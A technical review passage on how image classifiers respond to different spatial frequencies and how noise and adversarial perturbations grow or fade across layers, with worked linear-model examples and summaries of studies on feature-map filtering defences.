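A layer whose heat map has a bright centre can still be sensitive to white noise. If the layer is roughly linear, the mean squared change that white noise causes is proportional to the sum of the squared entries in the heat map. About 94 percent of the entries lie above a quarter of the Nyquist limit, so the squared entries below it must be 15 times as large as the others on average to account for even half of the change.

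There is also a mathematical reason to test with single waves. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) prove a result for a stack of convolutions with stride 1, wrap-around padding and no ReLUs. A single wave, with a suitable strength in each colour channel, changes the output at least as much as any other perturbation of the same size. The stack processes each frequency separately, so a mixture of frequencies cannot change the output more than the most effective single frequency does. The result still holds with skip connections or normalisation. With a stride of 2, the most effective perturbation can be a mixture of up to four waves that alias to the same frequency.

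Tsuzuku and Sato then tested ordinary networks, which have ReLUs. They searched for the single wave that changed the most predictions. One wave that altered each pixel by at most 10/255 of the brightness range changed around 40 percent of predictions across several architectures, and doubling its strength raised that to around 70 percent. In some of their heat maps, the most harmful frequencies were in the middle of the range.

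### Sensitivity from gradients

A heat map requires a separate run of the network for every frequency and image. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, obtain a similar profile from the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel. They prove that the DFT of this gradient gives the rate of change with each frequency in the image. Their measure, Fourier sensitivity, is the share of the gradient's power in each ring of equal frequency, excluding zero frequency and averaged over images. It describes the whole network, but the same calculation works on the output of any layer.

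Frequency sensitivity varied with the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet were generally sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low frequencies. Sensitivity also varied with architecture, as InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies than other ImageNet networks.

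A gradient describes only very small changes, so Krishnamachari and colleagues also added full-strength waves to the test images. The results agreed with the gradients. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors when the waves had medium-to-high frequencies, and the SVHN network when they had low-to-medium frequencies.

Grouping waves into rings makes these profiles look more high-frequency than measuring each wave separately would. In a 32-pixel image, the ring at 16 cycles contains about four times as many coefficients as the ring at 4 cycles, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would appear more sensitive at 16 cycles. Godfrey and colleagues instead average the sensitivity over the waves in each ring. If the squared sensitivity to a single wave halves between 4 and 16 cycles, their curve falls by about 29 percent, while the ring's total power doubles.

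This may partly explain why Godfrey and colleagues found that sensitivity generally fell with frequency in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their measure suits questions about single waves, while the ring totals are more relevant to white noise, which contains every wave in the ring.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also showed that networks trained on the same images can depend on different frequencies. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty on sensitivity to medium and high frequencies. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.1 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for an ordinarily trained network. On images that kept only frequencies up to 5 cycles, its accuracy was 78.3 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for the ordinary network. Coarse structure was therefore enough to classify most of these images, but the ordinary network had learned to depend on finer detail.

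### How training images shape the profile

Godfrey and colleagues attribute a network's frequency sensitivity to the spectrum of its training images. Their simplest model is a single linear layer that predicts a label from the image's Fourier coefficients $\hat{x}_k$ as $\sum_k v_k \hat{x}_k$. The model's sensitivity to frequency $k$ is the size of the weight $v_k$. Training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_k |v_k|^2$ on large weights. This is ridge regression, and the penalty is called weight decay in neural networks.

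Let $\tau_k$ be the variance of the training images at frequency $k$, and let $v_k^{\text{LS}}$ be the weight that training would choose without the penalty. If coefficients at different frequencies are uncorrelated, each frequency can be treated separately. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tau_k\,|v_k - v_k^{\text{LS}}|^2 + \lambda\,|v_k|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

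$$v_k = \frac{v_k^{\text{LS}}}{1+\lambda/\tau_k}.$$

A wrong weight causes little error at a frequency that hardly varies between images, so the penalty shrinks the weight more there. With λ = 1, the weight is 99 percent of its unpenalised value at a frequency with variance 100, half at one with variance 1, and 9 percent at one with variance 0.1. In natural images, variance falls roughly as 1/f², so if the variance is 100 at 1 cycle per image, it is 1 at 10 cycles and 0.1 at about 32.

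This does not always make the lowest frequencies the most influential, because the unpenalised weights also differ. If every frequency has the same correlation with the label, a frequency with less variance needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so its unpenalised weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\tau_k}$. After shrinkage, the weights for variances of 100, 1 and 0.1 are in the ratio 0.10 to 0.50 to 0.29. The weight is largest where the variance equals λ, in the middle of the range. This resembles the mid-frequency peak of the ImageNet networks, although they are much more complicated than this model.

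In linear networks, adding layers strengthens the effect. With one channel and $L$ layers, the overall weight at a frequency is the product of $L$ separate weights, and weight decay penalises the sum of their squares. For a given product $v$, this sum is smallest when all the weights have the same size, $|v|^{1/L}$. The penalty is then

$$\lambda L\,|v|^{2/L}.$$

With one layer, the penalty on an overall weight of 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the penalty on a weight of 1, so training gains little by removing the small weight. With ten layers, it is 40 percent of the penalty on a weight of 1, so training tends to remove weak frequencies altogether and keep the ones that reduce the error most.

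With two layers, the penalty is proportional to $|v|$, which statisticians call the LASSO. It subtracts $\lambda/\tau_k$ from the size of each unpenalised weight, or sets the weight to zero if its size is less than $\lambda/\tau_k$. The table compares the two cases for λ = 1 and an unpenalised weight of 1.

| Variance of the training images | Weight with one layer | Weight with two layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
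| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |

Godfrey and colleagues prove a corresponding result for many channels, in which the penalty applies to the singular values of the matrix at each frequency. The theory compares whole networks of different depths, so it does not predict that later layers of one network respond less to high frequencies than earlier layers do.

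### Tests on natural and filtered images

If the training images cause the low-frequency preference, removing their low frequencies should change that preference. To test this, Godfrey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet categories, and on high-pass-filtered copies of both. The filter removed a quarter of the frequencies in CIFAR-10 but less than 1 percent of those in ImageNette, whose images are larger. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and measured how strongly the class scores changed with each frequency.

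The clearest support came from networks with ReLUs and filters as large as the image. As depth or weight decay increased, their frequency sensitivity matched the spectrum of the training images more closely, for both natural and filtered images. Weight decay had the same effect in a small network with ordinary filters and max-pooling.

The frequency sensitivity of VGG networks also changed with the training images. With ordinary CIFAR-10, sensitivity generally fell as frequency increased, but with the filtered version it formed a U shape with its lowest point near the filter's cutoff. Filtering had a much smaller effect with ImageNette, though the effect was stronger with a different filter that removed a quarter of the frequencies.

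The results gave weaker support to the prediction about depth. Among VGG networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10, the deepest were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies, so there was no clear shift towards the spectrum of the images. On filtered CIFAR-10, the deeper networks seemed to follow the spectrum more closely. The results for VGG networks on ImageNette with the stronger filter were unclear.

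In ResNets, the sensitivity profile again depended on whether the training images were filtered, but depth had no clear effect. More weight decay seemed to make sensitivity rise with frequency, the opposite of the prediction for natural images, and Godfrey and colleagues do not know why. This failed prediction is important because much of the evidence on noise and feature maps comes from ResNets.

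A different training objective also reversed the profile. Godfrey and colleagues examined AlexNets trained on synthetic images that had most of their power at low frequencies. The contrastive objective brought the outputs for related inputs together and spread the outputs for all images evenly over a sphere. These networks were more sensitive to higher frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest, without proof, that strong low frequencies would otherwise dominate the outputs and prevent them from spreading evenly, so the network has to amplify the weaker high frequencies.

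The U shape on filtered images is also a problem for the theory. A frequency absent from the training images has zero variance, so its weight should shrink to zero, yet the networks remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies. Many were more sensitive to these frequencies after training than before, so their random initial weights don't fully explain the sensitivity.

Godfrey and colleagues think that nonlinearities, small filters and pooling are the more likely causes. Demodulation could contribute, because it gives later layers a use for low frequencies even if the images contain none. These layers may then also respond to a low-frequency wave added to the image.

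Wen and Jacot extend the analysis of weight penalties to networks with ReLUs. In their theory, each middle layer of a very deep network adds $1/m^2$ to the penalty for every frequency it keeps in a channel, where $m$ is the gain of the pooling filter at that frequency. Without pooling, every frequency adds the same amount. If pooling halves a frequency's amplitude, that frequency adds four times as much as one that pooling leaves unchanged. The penalty therefore favours maps with few frequencies, and pooling makes it favour low ones.

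The task also determines which frequencies the network keeps. Wen and Jacot trained a classifier of handwritten digits whose middle layers kept only six dimensions, all at zero frequency, which they attribute to the global pooling at the end. They trained another network to reproduce images of smooth shapes filled with a fine repeating pattern. All the signal in these images was at high frequencies, so the network had to demodulate them to obtain the shape. Its middle layers stored the shape at low frequencies and the pattern at its original high frequency. Both networks used filters as large as the image and learned simple tasks, so they are a limited guide to ordinary classifiers.

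### Decoding frequency bands

Kitessa and Zhao's decoding test used 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They divided each image's spectrum into 12 bands and computed each band's share of the power, excluding zero frequency. For each band, they fitted a linear predictor to estimate this share from a layer's values. The score was the correlation between the estimated and true shares on images not used for fitting.

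The three vision transformers studied were two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The table gives the mean correlation over the 12 bands on ImageNet.

| Model | First stage | Middle layer | Last layer | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
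| DINOv2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The correlation was highest in the middle layer for all three models, and the results on COCO were similar. High and low frequencies followed the same pattern, and the correlation fell by about the same amount across the spectrum from the middle to the last layer, so these models did not simply lose fine detail first.

The method partly causes the low scores at the first stage. The first stage converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers with a linear operation, and Kitessa and Zhao averaged these lists over all patches. For 14-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, averaging cancels every wave that does not repeat exactly every 14 pixels. Only 196 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel survive. The separate patches may still contain the detail lost in averaging.

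A linear predictor would have difficulty even without the averaging. Reversing the sign of a wave doesn't change its power but does reverse the sign of a linear layer's response, so a linear predictor can't calculate the power from that response unless an earlier nonlinear step does something like squaring. The increase towards the middle of the network therefore probably means the transformer has computed something close to the power in each band. It is not evidence that the middle layer contains more information about the image than the first.

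### Reconstructing images from convolutional features

For convolutional networks, the closest evidence comes from attempts to reconstruct the whole image from a layer's values. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start with random noise and adjust it until the network's output at the chosen layer matches the output for the original image, using a second term to favour images that look natural. In a network closely modelled on AlexNet, several layers kept photographically accurate information about the image, but at later layers a growing variety of images produced equivalent outputs.

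Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each layer of a nearly identical network. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the original images, but those from deeper layers had less fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which combines values from all positions. Colours and the rough positions of objects remained recognisable even in reconstructions from the class scores.

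The reconstructions can be blurred even when deep layers respond to fine detail, because these decoders minimise the mean squared error. The best possible reconstruction is therefore the average of all the images that could have produced the same values. If a layer detects stripes 4 pixels apart but does not record their exact position, the average over all possible positions is plain grey, so the decoder removes the stripes even though the layer responds strongly to them.

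The information recovered from a layer depends heavily on the reconstruction method. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) recovered surprisingly rich information from AlexNet's deep layers by using a training objective that also rewards natural-looking images. However, sharp texture in such a reconstruction is weak evidence that the layer encodes that texture, because the decoder can invent plausible detail.

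Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested whether the network's structure or its training causes the loss of detail. They trained the AlexNet layers and the decoder together, solely to reconstruct images. The combined network recovered images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. That layer can therefore retain fine detail despite the network's depth and downsampling, and much of the loss in the ordinary classifier comes from training it to classify. The structure does cause some loss, particularly the stride of 4 in the first layer. Without that stride, the reconstruction error was much lower.

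*Readout Representation* (2025) perturbed the features of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, and then reconstructed images from them. Reconstructions from the early and middle layers remained faithful even when the perturbations were substantial. A noisy feature map may therefore still contain a recoverable image, but the classifier's later layers do not necessarily recover it.

Recent work on vision transformers supports the distinction between the information a network can carry and the information it keeps. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) trained small decoders to reconstruct images from each layer of DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2. From the first layer to the last, the typical reconstruction error rose from about 0.9 to 3.9 percent of the brightness range, while the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier rose from 6.5 to 83.6 percent.

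*UniSpace* (2026) replaced the first stage of a trained transformer with random weights and left all later layers unchanged. The typical error in reconstructions from the last layer fell from about 9.0 to 5.8 percent of the brightness range. The later layers could therefore carry more detail than they did with the trained first stage.

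## How noise in the image grows or shrinks from layer to layer

A layer that responds to high-frequency patterns can still resist noise if it responds much more strongly to the differences between images. Measuring noise sensitivity at each layer therefore directly tests whether smooth feature maps resist noise. Such experiments have found that some networks become more sensitive to noise during training even as their filters become smoother.

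### Sensitivity to noise and to small deformations

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, introduced two matching measures of sensitivity. If $f_k(x)$ is the output of layer $k$ for image $x$, they are

$$G_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(x+\eta)-f_k(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(x_1)-f_k(x_2)\|^2}, \qquad D_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(\tau(x))-f_k(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_k(x_1)-f_k(x_2)\|^2}.$$

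$G_k$ is the sensitivity of layer $k$ to white noise $\eta$. A value of 1 means that the noise changes the layer's output as much as replacing the image with a different one would. $D_k$ is the layer's sensitivity to a deformation $\tau$, which shifts the image's pixels by small random amounts that vary smoothly across the image. In the main experiments, the shift near the centre of the image is about one pixel. The noise has the same total size as the average change in pixel values that the deformation causes, so the ratio $R_k = D_k/G_k$ compares the layer's sensitivity to two perturbations of equal size.

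Before training, R was close to 1, so deformations and noise had about the same effect. In modern networks, training usually reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1. Petrini and colleagues compared D, G and R at the output of many architectures with each network's error rate on clean test images. The table gives the correlations, computed on logarithms.

| Images | D and test error | G and test error | R and test error |
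| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, at 32 pixels | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

Error on clean images correlates negatively with G on all five datasets, so networks that made fewer errors tended to be more sensitive to noise. The tendency was strong on CIFAR-10 and weak on SVHN. G also rose when Petrini and colleagues trained the same architecture on more images.

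Training on more images may make a network more sensitive to noise because of the shape of the function it learns. Two similar images can belong to different classes, and an accurate classifier has to change its output steeply between them. A larger training set contains more of these pairs, so the network learns more steep changes, which also make its output react more to noise.

The negative correlation is evidence against the idea that networks become accurate by learning to ignore noise. It does not show that accurate networks misclassify noisy images more often, because G measures how far the output moves, and the output can move far without changing the predicted class.

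### Smoothing filters in trained networks

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, looked for the cause inside the network. They first checked whether the negative correlation was an artefact of training on clean images, but it persisted when they added white noise to the CIFAR-10 training images.

They then examined the filters of VGG11, a classifier with eight convolutional layers. They split each 3 by 3 filter into nine patterns, ordered from a constant pattern to a rapidly alternating one, and averaged the squared strength of each pattern over all the filters in a layer. In a random filter, all nine patterns are equally strong on average. In the VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, low-frequency patterns dominated only in layers 2 to 6. In the one trained on ImageNet, they dominated in every layer except the first.

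These layers had therefore learned to do something close to average pooling. This is good evidence for the premise that each layer smooths its input, at least in this architecture. It is also compatible with Heravi and colleagues' finding that learned filters pass high frequencies, since the seven filters they plotted came from a first layer.

Averaging over a region reduces sensitivity to deformations, because the average stays the same when a feature moves within the region. Networks can also reduce this sensitivity by combining channels. If one channel detects an edge and another detects the same edge slightly rotated, their sum responds to both.

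To separate the two methods, Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels between layers without changing any filter. This destroys useful combinations of channels but leaves the averaging within each filter intact. R still fell from layer to layer after the reconnection, but less than in the original networks, so the networks used both methods. On CIFAR-10, the reconnection made the most difference at layers 1, 7 and 8, whose filters were not low-frequency.

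For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the layer-by-layer plots show only the ratio R. A falling R means that deformations lose influence relative to noise, which can happen even if G stays constant or falls. Tomasini and colleagues used a much simpler task to measure D and G separately and explain their behaviour.

### How rectified noise accumulates

Each image in the simple task has two bright pixels on a blank background, and the network classifies the distance between them as above or below a threshold. Moving the pixels slightly does not affect the answer, so the network can discard their exact positions. AlexNet and VGG networks trained on this task became less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise from layer to layer. Reconnecting the channels made almost no difference, which indicates that smoothing within the filters caused these changes. As with photographs, the networks with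 the fewest errors were the most sensitive to noise.

The theory models the early layers as a single channel whose filters have equal positive weights and no bias. The calculation is simplest when the stride equals the filter width $F$, so each layer sums separate blocks of $F$ values. Suppose the image is a row of $L$ pixels and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

1. On a blank background, the first ReLU raises the average noise value from 0 to $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.
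2. The later filters have only positive weights, so no value becomes negative again and the later ReLUs change nothing.
3. After $k$ layers, each value in the map is a sum over $n = F^k$ pixels. The average of the summed noise grows in proportion to $n$, while its random spread grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.
4. When $n$ is large, the average dominates and the squared change in each value is proportional to $n^2$. The map has $L/n$ values, so the total squared change is proportional to $n$.
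5. A bright pixel adds the same amount to one value of the map at every layer, so the squared difference between two images stays roughly constant.

Noise sensitivity G grows in proportion to $n$, the size of the receptive field. Without the ReLU, the noise summed into each value would average zero, and its mean square would be proportional to $n$. Because the map has $L/n$ values, the total squared noise would not grow with $n$, and G would stay constant.

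The next table applies this to noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column compares the mean squared sums with and without the ReLU.

| Pixels summed | Plain sum: spread | Rectified sum: average | Rectified sum: spread | Squared noise, rectified ÷ plain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 8 | 25.5 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
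| 256 | 16 | 102 | 9.3 | 41 |

The ReLU halves the noise power at a single pixel and becomes a disadvantage only when many pixels are summed, because the rectified noise no longer averages to zero. With 256 pixels, the plain sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 16, while the rectified sum has a mean of around 102 and a standard deviation of about 9.

So almost all of the change is a uniform shift of the map, which later averaging cannot remove. If a later layer subtracted 102 from every value, the remaining spread would be smaller than without the ReLU. But the right amount depends on the strength of the noise, so a constant learned from clean images would not match it.

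G also grows in proportion to the width of the receptive field when layers have a stride of 1. Repeated averaging spreads each bright pixel into a bell-shaped bump whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The squared size of the bump falls as it widens, while the rectified noise stays at the same level because it already covers the whole map.

Sensitivity to deformations, D, falls as the filter widens in both cases. With a stride of 1, shifting a wide bump by one pixel changes it very little, and D falls in inverse proportion to the square of the width. With a stride equal to the filter width, moving a bright pixel matters only when it crosses from one block into the next. This becomes less likely as the blocks grow, so D falls in inverse proportion to the width.

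### Tests and limits of the theory

Tomasini and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks with 1,000 channels per layer. For a stride of 1, they trained a 12-layer network on rows of 32 pixels. Training changed the weights of the average first-layer filter from 0.013, 0.002 and −0.007 to 0.293, 0.261 and 0.293. The trained network's average filters were positive and nearly uniform through the first nine layers, as the theory assumes, and D and G changed with receptive field size as predicted.

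The test of G in this network is weaker than it looks, because the researchers applied the ReLU to the noise before adding it to the images. Ordinary noise had not grown as predicted over the range they could measure, probably because the receptive fields were too small. With filters three pixels wide, a bright pixel spreads into a bump with a standard deviation of only 2.8 pixels after 12 layers, and the table shows that rectified noise has little effect until the sum covers many pixels. The experiment therefore confirms that positive noise accumulates, but it does not test the step that makes the noise positive. Tomasini and colleagues mention applying the ReLU to the noise beforehand only for the network with a stride of 1. A seven-layer network with a stride of 2, trained to decide whether both bright pixels lie in the same block, also matched the predictions.

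The assumption of a blank background matters because rectification shifts the average mainly where a map is close to zero. If 256 values lie one standard deviation of the noise above or below zero, the shift in their sum is 21, compared with 102 for values at zero. At two standard deviations it is about 2. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU can therefore suppress most of the effect, but the theory has no such constants. An ordinary classifier can also rectify noise repeatedly. Even if all its filters are uniform, some can have positive weights and others negative ones, so a layer can subtract one channel from another and produce values around zero again.

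The theory also assumes that the images are sparse, with only a few bright pixels. Two photographs often differ in the same direction across neighbouring pixels, as when one has a bright sky where the other has a dark wall. Summing over $n$ such pixels makes the difference between the images grow in proportion to $n$, as the average of the rectified noise does. G would then level off instead of rising. Rectification would still cancel the benefit of pooling, since without rectification G would fall as $1/n$. Photographs contain both broad areas and small details, so they probably lie between the sparse case and this one. The maps in deep layers can be much sparser than the photograph, which makes the assumption more realistic there.

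A recent measurement on a trained classifier suggests that noise sensitivity rises with depth. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) added Gaussian noise or fog to the images given to an 18-layer ResNet. It counted a feature as robust if the feature's change, relative to the change in the image, stayed below a threshold. Most features in the first layers were robust, but the share fell progressively with depth, especially at strict thresholds. Because fog is mostly coarse, the decline under fog suggests that fine-grained noise and its rectification are not the only causes.

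### Noise injected inside the network

Noise can also shrink as it passes through a network. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of individual layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise vector was 10 percent as long as the layer's original input. The resulting change in each later layer, as a share of that layer's clean output, fell rapidly towards the higher layers.

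Arora and colleagues wanted to explain why networks with many more weights than training images still classify new images well. They argue that one can replace a layer's weights with a simpler approximation if later layers suppress the resulting errors. These errors behave much like Gaussian noise, so the experiment adds noise inside the network.

They explain the fading with a result about linear layers. For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $M$, suppose the noise is as long as $x$ on average in every direction. The mean squared noise in the output, relative to the squared length of the clean output, is

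$$\frac{\|M\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2},$$

where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of $M$. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, so the layer amplifies some of it strongly and some of it weakly. An image whose features lie mainly in the strongly amplified directions gains more than the noise does. Smaller noise scales the whole expression down but leaves this comparison unchanged.

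Arora and colleagues found that features line up with these directions much better in a trained network than in one with random weights, particularly from layer 8 of VGG-19 upwards. An AlexNet trained on randomly shuffled labels had poorer alignment than one trained on the correct labels. Noise suppression is therefore partly learned from meaningful data, and it does not require low-pass filters.

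How quickly noise fades also depends on the normalisation layers, which adjust the average and spread of each channel. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) injected noise into each layer in turn and measured its effect on every later layer. Networks whose normalisation also made the values more normally distributed were more robust than networks with ordinary batch normalisation.

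Noise that enters early can do harm even if it fades from layer to layer. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) added noise to one hidden layer at a time in small networks and found that accuracy fell more when the noise entered earlier. This was true for both additive and multiplicative noise, although additive noise reduced accuracy more.

### The growth of adversarial perturbations

An attacker can choose a perturbation that the network amplifies. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, added such perturbations and Gaussian noise to the input images of InceptionV3 and, for each, divided the change in a layer's output by the size of its clean output. Averaged over 30 images, this relative change grew through the network for adversarial perturbations and ended far higher than for random noise.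 *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018) summarises the result for random noise as no significant change across layers.

Liao and colleagues also trained a network to restore the original pixel values of attacked images before classification. For the stronger attacks designed with access to InceptionV3, the network reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 13.8 percent compared with 14.4 percent without the network. The small remaining perturbation grew in each successive layer until it was almost as large as that of the original attack.

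They then trained the cleaning network to restore the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. The images it produced contained more pixel noise than the attacked images, but this noise changed the final layer only about as much as random noise did, and accuracy rose to 69.2 percent. The size of a perturbation in the image therefore poorly predicts its size in the final layer.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, describe the same gradual growth and cite Liao and colleagues for it. Their own evidence is a set of example maps from the middle of a 50-layer ResNet. For a clean image, activity is concentrated on the relevant object, but after an attack it also appears in unrelated areas. In one example, the attacked network mistakes a digital clock for a space heater. Xie and colleagues caution that this feature noise is hard to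 measure and compare between networks, because a change in architecture or training can change the scale of all the features. The noise in these maps is their reason for adding blocks that filter the maps inside the network.

The growth may be less gradual than these descriptions suggest. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) computed the mean squared change per value in each layer and divided it by the previous layer's. They did this for two ResNets and two VGGs on each of three image collections. They used random crops, horizontal flips and random noise to set an upper bound on normal amplification for each step between layers. At least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5 percent of the adversarial images, compared with 3.6 percent of the images with harmless changes.

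The figure for harmless changes is low partly because those changes also set the bounds. The figure also combines noise with crops and flips, so it does not measure the growth of noise alone. But the comparison avoids a problem that Xie and colleagues raise, because a layer's scale affects harmless and adversarial changes equally and the bound adjusts to it.

On average, the largest amplification factor in a network made up 70 percent of the sum of all its factors. Yun and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations often grow sharply at a few steps. The measure exaggerates this somewhat, because a step that leaves a perturbation unchanged still contributes a factor of 1. With ten steps, one factor of 21 and nine factors of 1 would give 70 percent. Some adversarial images stayed within the bounds at every step, so an attack can succeed without large jumps.

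### Why noise can both grow and fade

These studies used different perturbations, added them at different places and compared them with different quantities.

| Study | Perturbation | Entry point | Divided by | Change with depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomasini and colleagues, simple tasks | White noise | Image | Difference between images | Grows |
| Arora and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Input of a chosen layer | Size of clean output | Fades |
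| Liao and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Image | Size of clean output | Little change |
| Liao and colleagues | Adversarial | Image | Size of clean output | Grows |

A single linear layer can produce all three kinds of growth and fading. Suppose its input has 100 independent directions, and the layer multiplies the first by 10, multiplies the second by 5 and leaves the other 98 unchanged. An image has a length of about 1 and lies almost entirely along the second direction, so the layer's output without noise has a length of about 5.

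Random noise with a length of 0.1, or 10 percent of the image's length, spreads evenly over the 100 directions. After the layer, its length is about 0.15. This is 3 percent of the clean output's length, so the noise has shrunk by the measure Arora and colleagues use.

An attacker can put the whole perturbation in the first direction. Its length then grows from 0.1 to 1, which is 20 percent of the length of the clean output. The layer therefore doubles the perturbation's relative size, from 10 to 20 percent, while it reduces random noise of the same initial size from 10 to 3 percent.

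Now suppose that two images have the same component along the second direction and differ only in the directions that the layer leaves unchanged. If the squared distance between them is 0.1 before the layer, it is still 0.1 after it. The layer raises the squared length of the random noise from 0.01 to 0.022, so G rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The noise has therefore grown relative to the difference between the images, even though it has shrunk relative to the whole output.

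This matters in ReLU networks because their feature maps often have a large positive average that is similar for many images. That average increases the norm of the clean output without helping to tell the images apart. For a classifier, comparing the noise with the difference between images is usually more relevant, though even G gives equal weight to all differences, and a classifier may depend on only a few of them.

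It matters where noise enters the network because noise added to the image passes through every rectification and pooling step, while noise added later skips the earlier ones. If the network pools 256 pixels in total but the noise enters when only a 16-fold sum remains, the 16-pixel row of the earlier table applies, and rectification raises the squared noise by a factor of at most 2.9 instead of 41. Noise that enters a deep layer is also added to maps that already contain strong features, whereas the theory of Tomasini and colleagues starts with noise on a blank background.

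Weak noise in an active layer passes through the ReLU almost as it would through a linear layer, so the explanation by Arora and colleagues applies well. Suppose the values before a ReLU are normally distributed around zero and the noise is a tenth as large. The noise changes the sign of only about 3 percent of the values and raises the average after the ReLU by half a percent. On a blank map, the same noise would shift the average 20 times as much.

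The effect of stronger noise can differ, depending on the layer. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measured how far each layer's response departs from proportionality as a perturbation grows, in five networks that convert images into lists of features. In the networks without adversarial training, the middle layers responded less than proportionally to strong perturbations. In the last layers of a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers, the response could be more than twice the proportional one. In an adversarially trained 50-layer ResNet, the response was more than proportional at every depth after the opening layers, and increasingly so towards the output. Extrapolating from weak noise can therefore overestimate the effect of strong noise in the middle of a network and underestimate it at the end.

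## Filtering feature maps inside the network

If deep feature maps contain mainly low frequencies, removing their high frequencies should hardly change a network's output. Some researchers have tested this by inserting low-pass filters between the layers of a trained network. Others have trained networks with filters or smoothing penalties, mostly to defend against noise or attacks. The two approaches give very different results because a network can adapt to a filter during training.

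### Filtering the image or the feature map

A low-pass filter has the same effect before or after a convolution with a stride of 1 (apart from the borders), because the convolution treats each frequency separately. With a ReLU after the convolution, the order matters. If an image contains 56-cycle stripes, a low-pass filter on the image with a cutoff at 28 cycles turns them into plain grey, and a channel tuned to the stripes outputs zero. The same filter applied after the ReLU keeps the channel's positive average, so later layers can still detect the stripes. Filtering a feature map therefore removes fine variation within the map, but not the map's dependence on fine detail in the image.

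A cutoff at the same fraction of the Nyquist limit also removes much coarser structure in a deep map than in the image. A quarter of the Nyquist limit is 32 cycles per image in a photograph 256 pixels wide, 8 cycles in a 64 by 64 map and one cycle in an 8 by 8 map.

### Filters added after training

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) compared the two kinds of filtering as a defence against stickers on stop signs. An algorithm designs the stickers so that a classifier mistakes the stop sign for another sign. The classifier was small, with three convolutional layers, and the attack targeted the version without a filter.

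| Blur | Accuracy on clean signs | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Image, 3 × 3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Image, 5 × 5 | 100% | 67.5% |
| First-layer maps, 3 × 3 | 100% | 65% |
| First-layer maps, 5 × 5 | 87.5% | 17.5% |

Blurring the maps worked better than blurring the image with a filter of the same size, although the strongest version misread one in eight clean signs. Part of the advantage may come from a difference in scale. For example, if the first layer has a stride of 2, a 5 by 5 blur on its maps covers about 10 by 10 pixels of the image. The test set had only 40 stop signs.

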